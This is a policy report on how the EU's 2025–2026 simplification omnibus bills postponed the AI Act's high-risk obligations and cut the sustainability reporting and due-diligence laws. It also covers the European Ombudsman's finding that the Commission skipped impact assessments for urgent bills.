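# EU simplification omnibus bills and the delay of the AI Act's high-risk obligations

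## The AI Act's high-risk rules and how EU laws are prepared and amended

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later, in stages. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers, and the first of these were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 and changed some of what they require.

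The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI omnibus, amends the AI Act and postpones its high-risk rules. It is one of a series of bills with which the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been trying to cut red tape since early 2025. The Commission drafted it without the impact assessment that major EU proposals normally carry, and Parliament and Council passed it in under eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act itself. Most industry groups consider the change necessary because the technical standards that companies were waiting for came late. Consumer and civil rights groups think the EU cut back protections too hastily. If a law's central duties can be postponed in the week before they start, companies also have less reason to prepare for the next deadline.

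### Which systems count as high-risk

The European Commission's *AI Act* web page describes the Act's four levels of risk for AI systems. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, or scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. Eight bans took effect in February 2025, and the AI omnibus added a ninth, on systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, from December 2026. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the next level down, but only under strict duties. Limited-risk systems mainly face transparency rules, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Minimal-risk systems face almost no new obligations. General-purpose models, the large models that chatbots run on, have a separate chapter, which began to apply in August 2025.

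A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Under employment, it covers tools that filter job applications, allocate tasks or monitor workers. Under essential services, it covers credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the triage of emergency calls, but leaves out fraud detection.

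A system on that list is not treated as high-risk if its provider (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or polishes work that a person has already finished. The provider documents this judgement before the system goes on sale and registers the system. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The exception never covers a system that profiles people.

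An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an independent body to check the product before sale. Section A of the annex lists twelve laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Manufacturers of these products must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as the product law's, though they may combine the paperwork.

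Section B lists eight more laws, which cover cars, tractors, trains, marine equipment and civil aviation. Hardly any of the AI Act applies directly to these products. Instead, the Act amends the sector laws to require the Commission to take the AI requirements into account when it writes technical rules under them. Until it writes those rules, a carmaker has little in the AI Act to comply with. Moving a product law from Section A to Section B can therefore matter a great deal to a manufacturer, even if the AI Act's requirements stay the same.

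### What the duties are, and when they were to start

The core requirements are in Articles 9 to 15. Under Article 9, a firm that sells CV-sorting software, for example, must run a risk management process throughout the product's life. As part of this process, it must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them by design where feasible. It must also test the software before sale against metrics fixed in advance, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable". Article 10 requires the training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The firm must also look for biases in the data that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them.

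Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the software complies, and Article 12 requires the software to keep automatic logs. Article 13 requires the firm to give the employer who buys the tool usable instructions that include the tool's accuracy figures and known limits. Under Article 14, the design must allow a person to understand the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against attackers who tamper with the training data.

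Beyond these seven articles, the provider needs a quality management system, a conformity assessment before sale and a CE marking, and must keep its documentation for ten years. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

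The Act as adopted set its deadlines in months from entry into force. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, a law firm's copy of the provision, gives the calendar dates as 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The AI omnibus moved these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline* of the simplification packages.

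The starting date also determines which systems the high-risk rules cover. Article 111(2), the legacy clause, exempted high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 unless their design later changed significantly. Only systems meant for public authorities had to comply regardless, within six years of the Act's entry into force. A hiring tool sold in July 2026 and never redesigned could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules permanently, while the same tool first sold a month later would have to follow them.

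### Why companies were waiting for standards

Engineers cannot work out what to build from the terms "acceptable", "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" alone. EU product law has long left such details to standards. In a text on the AI standards, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, traces this approach to 1985, when the EU began to limit its product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies.

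Two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft the standards for the AI Act in a joint committee they set up in June 2021. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten subjects on which the Commission asked them for standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Once a standard is finished, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

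Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may comply in another way, as long as its technical documentation describes its solutions in detail. Compliance was therefore still possible without standards, but it was more expensive and less certain, because a firm could spend heavily on its own interpretation of "appropriate" and then find that a later standard or an authority required something different.

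The standards were late. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the work was behind schedule and would probably run into 2026. That October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Even then, they aimed to have the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, after the Annex III duties were supposed to begin (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The standard on quality management reached the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, ten weeks after the original start date for those duties, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

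The European Parliament and Council cite these delays in the recitals to the AI omnibus as a reason for the amendment, along with the slow creation of national authorities and testing arrangements. They are right about the facts, which are a good argument for some postponement. But the facts don't establish how long the postponement should be, and they have little bearing on whether the duties themselves needed to change.

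### How the EU normally prepares a law

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws. For important proposals, it follows its Better Regulation rules, which consist of guidelines and a "toolbox" that it wrote itself. Under the rules in force when the Commission prepared the 2025 bills, the process normally began with a call for evidence, a short notice that describes the problem and invites comments. A wider public consultation and an impact assessment followed. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body within the Commission that includes outside experts, reviews the draft assessment and can send it back for more work. The other Commission departments then comment on the draft law, and the commissioners adopt it as a formal proposal.

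The proposal goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, where national ministers sit. Each works out its own position. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues to agree on a compromise text, which both institutions vote on. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with an impact assessment. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the two institutions signed the Act on 13 June 2024 after their final votes.

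Even a small amendment to the AI Act needs the same agreement between Parliament and Council as the Act did. But the Commission can skip steps when preparing the amending law.

The impact assessment is the most important step here. It describes the problem and the objectives, sets out several options for action, and compares their economic, social and environmental effects. It also shows which alternatives the Commission rejected and why. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) says the rules call for an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant effects and the Commission has different policy options to choose from. A proposal that needs an impact assessment also needs a public consultation.

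The Commission made a second commitment in the 2016 Interinstitutional Agreement on Better Law-Making, where it promised Parliament and Council that it "will carry out" impact assessments of initiatives with significant expected effects. Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that under the agreement, initiatives in the Commission's annual work programme should also have an impact assessment "as a general rule". The Commission had announced a digital omnibus in its 2025 work programme.

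The Commission need not write an assessment if it has little or no real choice about what to propose, because there are then no options to compare. It may also grant a derogation, an exemption from its own rules, "for good reasons". The rules list political urgency, confidentiality and security as examples but do not define political urgency, a gap that the European Ombudsman criticised in 2026.

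Under the rules, the department in charge must request a derogation in the Commission's internal planning system and justify it, and the member of the Commission responsible for better regulation must agree. If the need arises later, a director in the Commission's central secretariat decides, in consultation with that member's staff. When the Commission drops a required impact assessment, it should publish an analytical document within three months of the proposal, setting out the evidence and cost estimates behind the proposal. For omnibus bills, this has been a staff working document. Few rules govern what this document must contain, so the Commission can leave out the comparison of options, which is the most useful part of an impact assessment. The Better Regulation rules expressly state that they are not legally binding, so in practice the Commission decides whether its own exemptions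 are justified.

### The omnibus packages of 2025

An omnibus bill is a single proposal that amends several EU laws, or many parts of one, for a common purpose. The Commission usually presents such bills in packages by policy area. The AI omnibus is one of two bills in the digital package. The other, the data omnibus, would amend the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and several laws on data and cybersecurity.

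The political push came largely from the 2024 Draghi report on why the EU economy was falling behind its rivals. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, identified the accumulation of rules as one cause. In a passage quoted by Niestadt, he wrote that "[e]xcessive regulatory and administrative burden can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies". He called for simpler EU law, with special consideration for small and medium-sized firms. In November 2024 the heads of government called for a "simplification revolution" in their Budapest declaration, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules*.

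The Commission wants to cut the administrative burden by at least 25% for businesses in general and at least 35% for small and medium-sized firms, saving €37.5 billion a year by the end of its term in 2029. These targets count what rules cost the firms that follow them, but not how the rules benefit people such as job applicants or patients.

During 2025 the European Commission presented ten packages:

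| Package | Subject | Presented |
|---|---|---|
| I | Sustainability reporting, due diligence and the carbon border levy | 26 February 2025 |
| II | EU investment programmes | 26 February 2025 |
| III | Common agricultural policy | 14 May 2025 |
| IV | Small mid-caps (firms above small-business size with fewer than 750 staff) and digital paperwork | 21 May 2025 |
| V | Defence readiness | 17 June 2025 |
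| VI | Chemicals | 8 July 2025 |
| VII | Digital rules, including the AI Act | 19 November 2025 |
| VIII | Environment | 10 December 2025 |
| IX | Cars | 16 December 2025 |
| X | Food and feed safety | 16 December 2025 |

The European Commission's main overview dates the second package to 14 May 2025, but another Commission page gives 26 February. The earlier date fits the document's number, COM(2025) 84, which is in the same sequence as the sustainability bills from that day. Two more packages, on taxation and energy labels, followed in June 2026.

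In several of these packages, the Commission put urgent postponements of deadlines in a short bill that could pass quickly, and the more contentious substantive changes in other bills, which took longer. On 21 May 2025, for example, it proposed a two-year delay to battery companies' duty to check their supply chains, and the EU adopted the delay on 18 July. The chemicals package also had a separate bill on dates, which the EU adopted that November, months before any deal on the rest. For the AI Act, the Commission put the new dates and the substantive changes into one bill, so Parliament and Council could not move the August 2026 deadline until they had agreed on the rest of the bill.

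## The 2025 sustainability package that delayed company duties and then cut them

The Commission first put delays and cuts in separate bills in Omnibus I, the package of 26 February 2025. One bill postponed large companies' duties under two sustainability laws, and the other reduced those duties. Parliament and Council passed the postponement in less than seven weeks. They spent a year on the second bill and cut the laws more deeply than the Commission had proposed.

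### What the two laws required

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), in force since January 2023, requires companies to report how climate change and other sustainability problems threaten their business, and how their business affects people and the environment. They must follow common European standards, include information about their suppliers and customers where it matters, and have an auditor or similar body check the report.

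The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the postponement bill, gives the original timetable. Listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees had to publish their first reports in 2025, covering 2024. Other large companies were to follow in 2026, and listed small and medium-sized firms in 2027.

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) requires companies to act as well as disclose. They must identify and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, subsidiaries and supply chains. A clothing company, for example, might have to look for forced labour in its suppliers' factories and address any it finds.

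The EU adopted the CSDDD on 13 June 2024, the day on which Parliament and Council signed the AI Act. It was to apply in three stages:

- from July 2027, to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover;
- from July 2028, to those with more than 3,000 employees and €900 million;
- from July 2029, to the rest, down to 1,000 employees and €450 million.

By the last stage, the Commission expected it to cover about 6,000 EU companies and 900 foreign ones.

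Both laws are directives, which bind companies only once member states have written them into national law. Member states had until July 2026 to pass their due diligence laws. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly.

### Seven weeks for the delay

The first bill delayed reporting by two years for companies due to start in 2026 or 2027. It also gave member states an extra year to pass their due diligence laws and the largest companies an extra year to comply.

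The European Commission argued that delaying the reporting duties would keep companies from spending money on reports for a year or two, only to drop out of the law's scope. The two-year delay would have lost this main justification if Parliament and Council had later rejected the cuts in the second bill. The Commission's reason for delaying the due diligence duties did not depend on the cuts. It said companies needed time to prepare and to take account of guidelines that it had not yet issued.

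The Council endorsed the text unchanged on 26 March 2025. On 1 April, Parliament voted by 427 to 221, with 14 abstentions, to use its urgent procedure, which allowed a final vote two days later. The centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) refused to support the urgent procedure because they had no wider agreement on the package with the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the liberals and the Greens, according to Agence Europe's *Thursday 3 April, European Parliament to hold emergency vote*.

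The four groups then agreed to work together on the omnibus. On 3 April they passed the delay without amendment (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives green light to postpone CSRD and CSDDD directives*). The vote was 531 to 69, with 17 abstentions (European Parliament's *Sustainability and due diligence*).

The Council gave its final approval on 14 April, and *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025), known as the stop-the-clock directive, took effect on 17 April. To move this fast, Parliament and Council invoked an exception to the eight weeks that national parliaments normally have to examine a draft EU law. Member states had until 31 December 2025 to put the new reporting dates into national law, just before the second group of companies was originally due to start reporting.

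The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called the delay "not a pause, but a real U-turn". In April 2025 this was a forecast, because the directive changed only dates. The EU later dropped the duties for most of the companies concerned.

### A year for the cuts

In its second bill, the Commission proposed to limit mandatory reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees, which would exempt about 80% of those covered. The bill would also drop the planned extra standards for particular industries and limit how much information large companies could demand from smaller ones in their supply chains. It would keep the due diligence law's size thresholds, but have companies focus on their direct business partners and check their due diligence measures every five years instead of every year.

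The Council settled its position on 23 June 2025. Parliament voted on 22 October without adopting a text (voting record in European Parliament, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*, 2025), then agreed on a position on 13 November by 382 to 249. At that point it wanted to limit reporting to companies with more than 1,750 employees and €450 million in turnover (Sustainability Reports, *Sustainability reporting and due diligence*, 2025).

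Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2025. A week later Parliament approved it by 428 to 218, with 17 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Final green light from European Parliament for first ‘omnibus’ simplification package* (2025). The Council approved it on 24 February 2026, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) entered into force on 18 March.

Once the two laws were open for amendment, Parliament and the Council both pushed for much sharper cuts than the Commission had proposed, as ESG Today's *EU States Give Final Approval to Omnibus Package to Cut Sustainability Reporting* noted. The table shows the main thresholds for EU companies. The shares are estimates that compare each version with the original scope.

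| | Before | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CSRD: companies covered** | Large companies, meaning those above two of three limits (250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million balance sheet), and listed small and medium-sized firms | More than 1,000 employees, and either turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €25 million | More than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million |
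| **CSRD: share released** | – | About 80% | About 90% |
| **CSDDD: companies covered** | More than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million | Unchanged | More than 5,000 employees and turnover above €1.5 billion |
| **CSDDD: share released** | – | None through size thresholds | The "vast majority" |

Exempting 90% of companies instead of 80% halves the number that still have to report. The final due diligence thresholds are the same as those for the first stage of the original timetable. The EU had planned to start with the largest companies and extend the law to smaller ones in two later stages, which it abolished.

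Parliament and Council also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability and the duty to prepare climate transition plans, and capped fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. They postponed the due diligence law a second time, and companies must now comply by July 2029, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026).

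Some companies had already published a report for 2024 when the EU raised the threshold above their size. Member states may excuse them from reporting for 2025 and 2026, and from 2027 the duty no longer covers them. They may have paid for a reporting system that they needed only once. The final directive provides for a review of whether the new scope still produces enough data, which could lead the Commission to propose widening the scope again.

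### Why the Commission did not wait for evidence

The European Commission gave two main reasons for acting immediately. The first was economic. In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry into the second bill, it cited strong competition from other jurisdictions, a worsening security situation and the Draghi report's finding that more than 60% of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment. The second was that more companies would soon have to report, and member states were due to write the due diligence rules into national law by July 2026.

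The Commission said it presented both bills on the same day because proposing the delay first and the changes later would have left companies and legislators unsure what it intended and made the process longer. It added that presenting them together had the advantage of "providing more time for legislative negotiations" on the second bill.

That is a reasonable case for announcing both steps at once, but a weaker one for preparing the second bill without an impact assessment. Once the delay took effect, the next group of companies did not have to publish reports until 2028, and no company faced due diligence duties before July 2028, so the deadlines no longer ruled out an assessment. The Commission could have proposed the delay, said what kind of changes it had in mind, and assessed them properly during the delay. Companies would have had to wait longer for the final rules, which is a real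 drawback because a firm can't sensibly hire staff or buy software for duties it may never have.

The Commission acknowledged in the postponement bill that it had been unable to evaluate either law, because no company had applied the due diligence rules and the first sustainability reports were only just appearing. In place of an impact assessment, it published a *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which covers the existing rules, stakeholder feedback, the reasons for the changes and the expected savings. Staff based the figures partly on the due diligence law's original impact assessment, adjusted for inflation and for changes that Parliament and Council made before adopting the law.

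Eight civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman. They argued that if conditions had changed so much that the EU had to amend a law before anyone applied it, the Commission could hardly rely on an old assessment that had supported a broad scope and strong duties. It should have gathered new evidence on what had changed. The Ombudsman later found maladministration in how the Commission prepared this and other urgent bills, including giving its own departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on this one.

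The complainants' objection is strongest on the laws' benefits. The Commission could estimate compliance costs in advance, and the updates it described to the Ombudsman all concerned costs and savings. But it takes years of applying the laws to find out whether sustainability reports change what investors do or whether due diligence reduces abuses in factories. The delay made this harder to learn, because without it a much larger group of companies would have published their first reports in 2026, the year the Council gave final approval to the cuts.

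The Commission proposed the delay and the cuts on the same day, so the delay did not cause the cuts. But it gave Parliament and Council a year to deepen them while most of the affected duties had yet to start. Business groups had asked for this sequence, with a pause first so that the EU could then concentrate on simplification. Civil society groups had asked the Commission to keep the rules and clarify them through guidance.

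### What the AI omnibus has in common with Omnibus I

The Commission prepared the AI omnibus in much the same way. It proposed to change the AI Act before the law's main duties had started, cited an approaching deadline, and did not carry out an impact assessment.

Postponing the sustainability reports made sense mainly because the Commission wanted to abolish the duty for most of the companies involved. But the AI Act's deadline would have been a problem even if nobody had wanted to change the duties, because the technical standards were going to be late. The due diligence law is the closer parallel to the AI Act, since the companies it covers were also waiting for guidance on how to comply.

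After April 2025, supporters of deeper cuts to the sustainability laws could negotiate without much hurry, because a separate bill had already delayed the duties, whether or not the talks succeeded. The S&D had tried to get a wider agreement before the delay went through. Once it had voted for the delay, it could no longer use that vote to bargain for a milder second bill. The AI omnibus had no separate bill on dates, so the approaching deadline left less time to add further cuts, but also less time to examine the changes already proposed.

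Combining a delay and cuts in one bill also makes it harder to tell whether legislators supported both. In Omnibus I, 69 members of Parliament voted against the delay and 218 against the cuts, so many were willing to give companies more time but not to reduce their duties. A single final vote on the AI omnibus could not show that difference.

The AI Act could still follow the same pattern of delay followed by cuts. The new dates leave time for the Commission to propose further changes before companies have to comply. For the due diligence law, the EU moved the start for the largest companies from July 2027 to July 2028, and ten months later moved it again, to July 2029.

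## The European Ombudsman's finding on three urgent bills

The complaint about Omnibus I reached Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, in April 2025. Her office had already received two similar complaints, about a farm-policy bill from 2024 and a pair of bills on migrant smuggling from 2023. In all three cases the Commission had called its proposals urgent and skipped the impact assessment and the public consultation. On 25 November 2025 Anjinho found that the Commission's shortcomings in the three cases, taken together, amounted to maladministration.

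The Ombudsman did not examine the AI omnibus. The Commission had proposed that bill only six days earlier, and gave a different reason for leaving out the impact assessment. Her finding also does not bind the Commission. She can inspect files, make recommendations and require a formal reply, but she cannot annul a law or force an institution to change its procedures. The inquiry still helps in judging the AI omnibus, because it shows how the Commission exempts bills from its own rules, and because the Commission promised to do better in a revision of those rules.

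### Three reasons for urgency

Of the three bills, the farm bill had the strongest case for urgency. In early 2024 farmers in many member states were protesting, partly against EU environmental rules they found too burdensome. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that some protests had turned violent and might get out of hand. On 15 March it proposed to give farmers more flexibility in meeting the environmental rules. Parliament and Council passed the bill within two months, without substantial changes. Two environmental groups, ClientEarth and BirdLife, complained.

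The Commission presented the migrant smuggling bills on 28 November 2023, at an international conference on the subject. One bill was meant to strengthen police cooperation and the role of Europol, the EU's police agency. The other set minimum rules against helping people to enter or stay in the EU without permission. The Commission cited rising irregular migration, smugglers' fast-changing methods and its president's public commitment to act. The complaint came from EDRi, a digital rights network, and PICUM, which works for the rights of undocumented migrants.

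Neither smuggling bill had become law when Anjinho made her recommendation two years later. The European Commission says an impact assessment takes just over a year on average, so it could probably have finished one while Parliament and Council were still negotiating.

For Omnibus I, the Commission cited the weak economy and approaching deadlines. Anjinho noted that the Commission's own website and staff working documents called simplification a "priority", which is not the same as an emergency.

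Nobody disputed that all of these bills would normally have needed an impact assessment. But the Commission had interpreted the undefined term "political urgency" broadly enough to cover street protests, smuggling trends and its own leaders' changing priorities. The European Ombudsman wrote that, on that reading, "any situation could in principle be considered 'urgent'" if the Commission's leaders decided it was.

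### What the Ombudsman found in the files

Anjinho's staff asked to see the decisions that exempted the bills. In all three cases, the instruction had come from above, not from the department drafting the bill. For Omnibus I, the Commission produced an email in which a deputy secretary-general told the departments, without giving a reason, to prepare a "Staff Working Document". The departments took this to mean that they should not do an impact assessment.

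For the farm and smuggling bills, the Commission had no written record of a decision to grant the exemption. It argued that its leaders had implicitly approved the exemption by approving later steps, such as the start of the internal consultation. It added that they had asked for the farm bill without an impact assessment. This may well be true, but an outsider still can't tell what alternatives they considered or why they thought an assessment was impossible. Anjinho could not establish whether the Commission had followed its own procedure.

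The internal consultation on Omnibus I ran from Friday evening to Saturday evening. Commission departments normally get at least ten working days to comment on a draft law, or 48 hours under the fast-track procedure. The Commission replied that it had held a technical meeting that Saturday morning and that every department had commented in time. Anjinho doubted that they could all have given meaningful comments, and found no record of why the Commission could not wait 48 hours. Another day would have made little difference, since the bill then spent a year in Parliament and Council.

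The Commission published its supporting analysis for Omnibus I with the proposal. For the smuggling bills, it missed its own three-month deadline, taking four and a half months for one analysis and five and a half for the other. It published the analysis for the farm bill more than nine months after the proposal and seven months after the bill had become law.

Before proposing the farm bill, the Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations. It said it did so deliberately, because it wanted to hear from those "directly concerned" and already knew roughly what environmental groups thought. Anjinho saw no reason why it could not have consulted others in the same time, and did not accept that environmental groups had no direct concern with a bill that might affect the environment.

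For Omnibus I, the Commission relied partly on a two-day meeting in February 2025, to which it invited mostly industry representatives. It could not explain how it had chosen them. Its earlier consultations had dealt with simplification and reporting duties in general, so people who cared about the due diligence law may not have realised it was at stake. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a Transparency International EU study of lobbying on Omnibus I, also found that large companies and firms linked to US interests were over-represented.

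One of the disputed duties was legally binding. The European Climate Law requires the Commission to check every proposal against the EU's climate targets and publish the result when it adopts the proposal. The Commission said it had done this for Omnibus I and the farm bill. As evidence for Omnibus I, it offered a calculation of how many companies would have to report at different size thresholds, which was not labelled as a climate assessment. For the farm bill, it had no record of a check from before the late analysis. Anjinho criticised the missing records and the unclear publication of the results, but did not say that the Commission had broken the Climate Law.

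The Ombudsman also declined to judge whether the evidence behind the bills was good enough, leaving that mainly to Parliament and Council. She did say that the Commission's reliance on years-old impact assessments could raise "legitimate doubts". She therefore found that the Commission had prepared the bills badly, but not that their content was wrong.

### Whether the Commission must follow its own rules

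The European Commission's main defence was that the Better Regulation rules do not bind it and allow exemptions in urgent cases. It added that public consultations normally last 12 weeks and that this was incompatible with an urgent need to act.

Anjinho relied on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that an authority limits its discretion when it publishes rules about its own conduct, even if the rules are not law. The authority may depart from them in a particular case, but only for reasons compatible with equal treatment. If it gives no adequate reason, it risks disappointing the "legitimate expectations" of people who relied on the rules. Companies and campaign groups rely on the Commission's rules when they plan their work around its consultations and try to obtain its impact assessments early enough to influence the proposal.

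Anjinho agreed with the Commission that it must be able to act quickly and needs some discretion to decide what is urgent. She wanted it to define urgency, and to give and record its reasons for each exception. The Commission's argument that its rules are not binding is a poor answer to this, because it can record its reasons and remain free to make exceptions. Whether a court would enforce any of this is a separate question.

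The Commission also argued that Parliament and Council had by then adopted the bills or were in advanced negotiations on them, which showed that they considered the evidence sufficient. This is hard to accept for the farm bill, since they passed it seven months before they could read the analysis. Legislators can also vote for a bill because they want the result, whatever they think of the evidence. The complainants pointed out that Parliament considered it necessary to carry out its own substitute impact assessments for the smuggling bills.

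### The Commission's promises

Anjinho recommended that the Commission define urgency, record who requests and grants each exemption and on what grounds, and explain the exemption when it publishes the bill. She also asked for a procedure that preserves some evidence-gathering and consultation even when time is short.

In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission maintained that all the bills had been urgent for objective reasons, but accepted much of the criticism of its record-keeping. In future, departments would have to request exemptions early and justify them in detail. The Commission would record each exemption and explain it to the public. It would also give reasons whenever an internal consultation lasted less than 48 hours. It promised only to "reflect on more transparent parameters" for defining urgency.

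These parameters appeared on 28 April 2026 in the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), a policy paper with the number COM(2026) 380. To decide whether a bill is urgent, the Commission will consider factors such as:

- "the existence or anticipation of shocks or crises", including in the EU's external relations;
- "potential consequences in the absence of immediate action";
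- "legal deadlines";
- "political context creating a need for urgent action".

All the bills in the inquiry would probably have met at least one of these tests, so the list describes the Commission's existing practice more than it restricts it. The farm protests were a political context, the sustainability laws had legal deadlines, and the Commission could have called the rise in smuggling a crisis.

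The new procedure for urgent bills is a bigger change. If the Commission expects a bill to have significant effects, it now says it will prepare an impact assessment "where feasible" and have the Regulatory Scrutiny Board review it, rather than drop the assessment altogether. It will also, in principle, publish a call for evidence. The commissioner responsible for better regulation may waive these steps only in exceptional circumstances. The staff working document that replaces the assessment must then at least define the problem, explain the chosen approach and assess the main effects, including costs and benefits.

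If the Commission applies this strictly, bills like Omnibus I will get more scrutiny than they did in 2025. But the Commission itself decides what is feasible and what is exceptional.

The Commission also introduced a category of "targeted initiatives", which are bills that aim to make an existing law more effective and efficient without significantly altering its policy objectives. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board will still be able to give a negative opinion on the impact assessment for a major new law or revision, but it will only recommend improvements for a targeted initiative. However, the Board will now see some proposals that it previously did not review.

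In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described Omnibus I as "preserving the policy objectives" of the sustainability laws and improving their effectiveness, which is very close to its later definition of a targeted initiative. Yet the bill would have released most companies from the reporting duty. If it can count as targeted, so can most bills that the Commission presents as simplification.

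The European Commission also had a fair complaint about Parliament and the Council. In 2016, both promised to assess the effects of their own substantial amendments when they considered it appropriate and necessary. According to the Commission, Parliament has stopped doing so and the Council never started. Parliament and the Council made some of the deepest cuts in Omnibus I, so even a perfect impact assessment of the Commission's proposal would not have covered those cuts.

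### Why the Ombudsman still had doubts

Anjinho closed the three cases on 23 June 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), she welcomed the Commission's constructive reply but said she could not yet tell whether its measures would work. She considered "political context" too vague and feared the Commission could use it to treat its own political priorities as urgent again. In her view, the Commission had not done enough to prevent urgent law-making from becoming the norm in the EU.

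The Ombudsman also had doubts about the new record-keeping procedure, which seemed to cover only requests that departments send up to the Commission's leadership. In the cases she had examined, the leadership had sent the instruction down. The Commission had not said how it would record such instructions, so its reform could miss the practice that had caused the problem.

The three-month deadline for the supporting analysis was also too long. Parliament and Council passed the farm bill in two months, so the Commission could have met the deadline and still published the analysis after the vote. Anjinho had suggested publishing it with the proposal.

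Anjinho was also unsure that a call for evidence would be enough. The Commission issues one at the start, when it has said little about what it might propose. She wanted people to be able to comment on its preferred options once it had worked them out. The Commission mentioned "reality checks", meetings about how rules work in practice, as another way to consult people. The complainants objected that these usually include only company representatives. The Commission had also promised in February that its staff working documents would summarise what stakeholders had said, but left this out of the list in April.

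The complainants also raised a conflict of interest. The commissioner who promotes simplification decides whether a simplification bill may skip the impact assessment, and no one else takes over the decision if that commissioner is also responsible for the bill. Valdis Dombrovskis holds the post, and he signed the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman.

Anjinho ended the inquiry because the Commission had broadly agreed to act and she could not judge the results until it had revised its rules and applied them. She said she would monitor the matter through future complaints.

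### The revised rules

The Commission had planned to simplify its Better Regulation rules before Anjinho made her recommendation, and critics feared that it would use the revision to make the exceptions normal. In February 2026 more than 50 academics warned that the plans would let the Commission "sidestep traditional impact assessments and public consultations", according to Agence Europe's *Some 50 academics denounce attempt by European Commission to “institutionalise deregulation”*. The April paper did not reassure them all. ClientEarth's *EU’s Better Regulation update fails to put science and people back* (2026) called it a "missed opportunity", and AK Europa reported that nearly 60 civil society groups and trade unions had asked the Commission to change course.

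There is a case for reform that has little to do with deregulation. *Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Bruegel, called the existing framework solid but found gaps in its coverage and quality. It recommended more consistent application and stronger oversight. The Commission's plan to assess more bills could close some of those gaps, but its wide discretion over exemptions makes consistent application less likely.

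The Commission began to apply the new approach in April 2026, five months after it proposed the AI omnibus, but the detailed rules took longer. At the end of August, its *Better regulation* web page still offered the guidelines from November 2021, with a toolbox from December 2025. In October, Kergueno and colleagues described the revision as ongoing. They criticised it for letting a single commissioner decide on exemptions from consultation and for setting no transparency or balance requirements for targeted consultations.

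By early December the Commission appears to have produced a new Better Regulation "handbook". Penfrat (2026) quoted ClientEarth on social media as saying that the handbook "weakens scrutiny, sidelines independent expertise" and builds corporate influence into the Commission's rulebook.

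## How the Commission prepared the AI bill without an impact assessment

In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause to the AI Act. In July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year delay in an open letter. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties.

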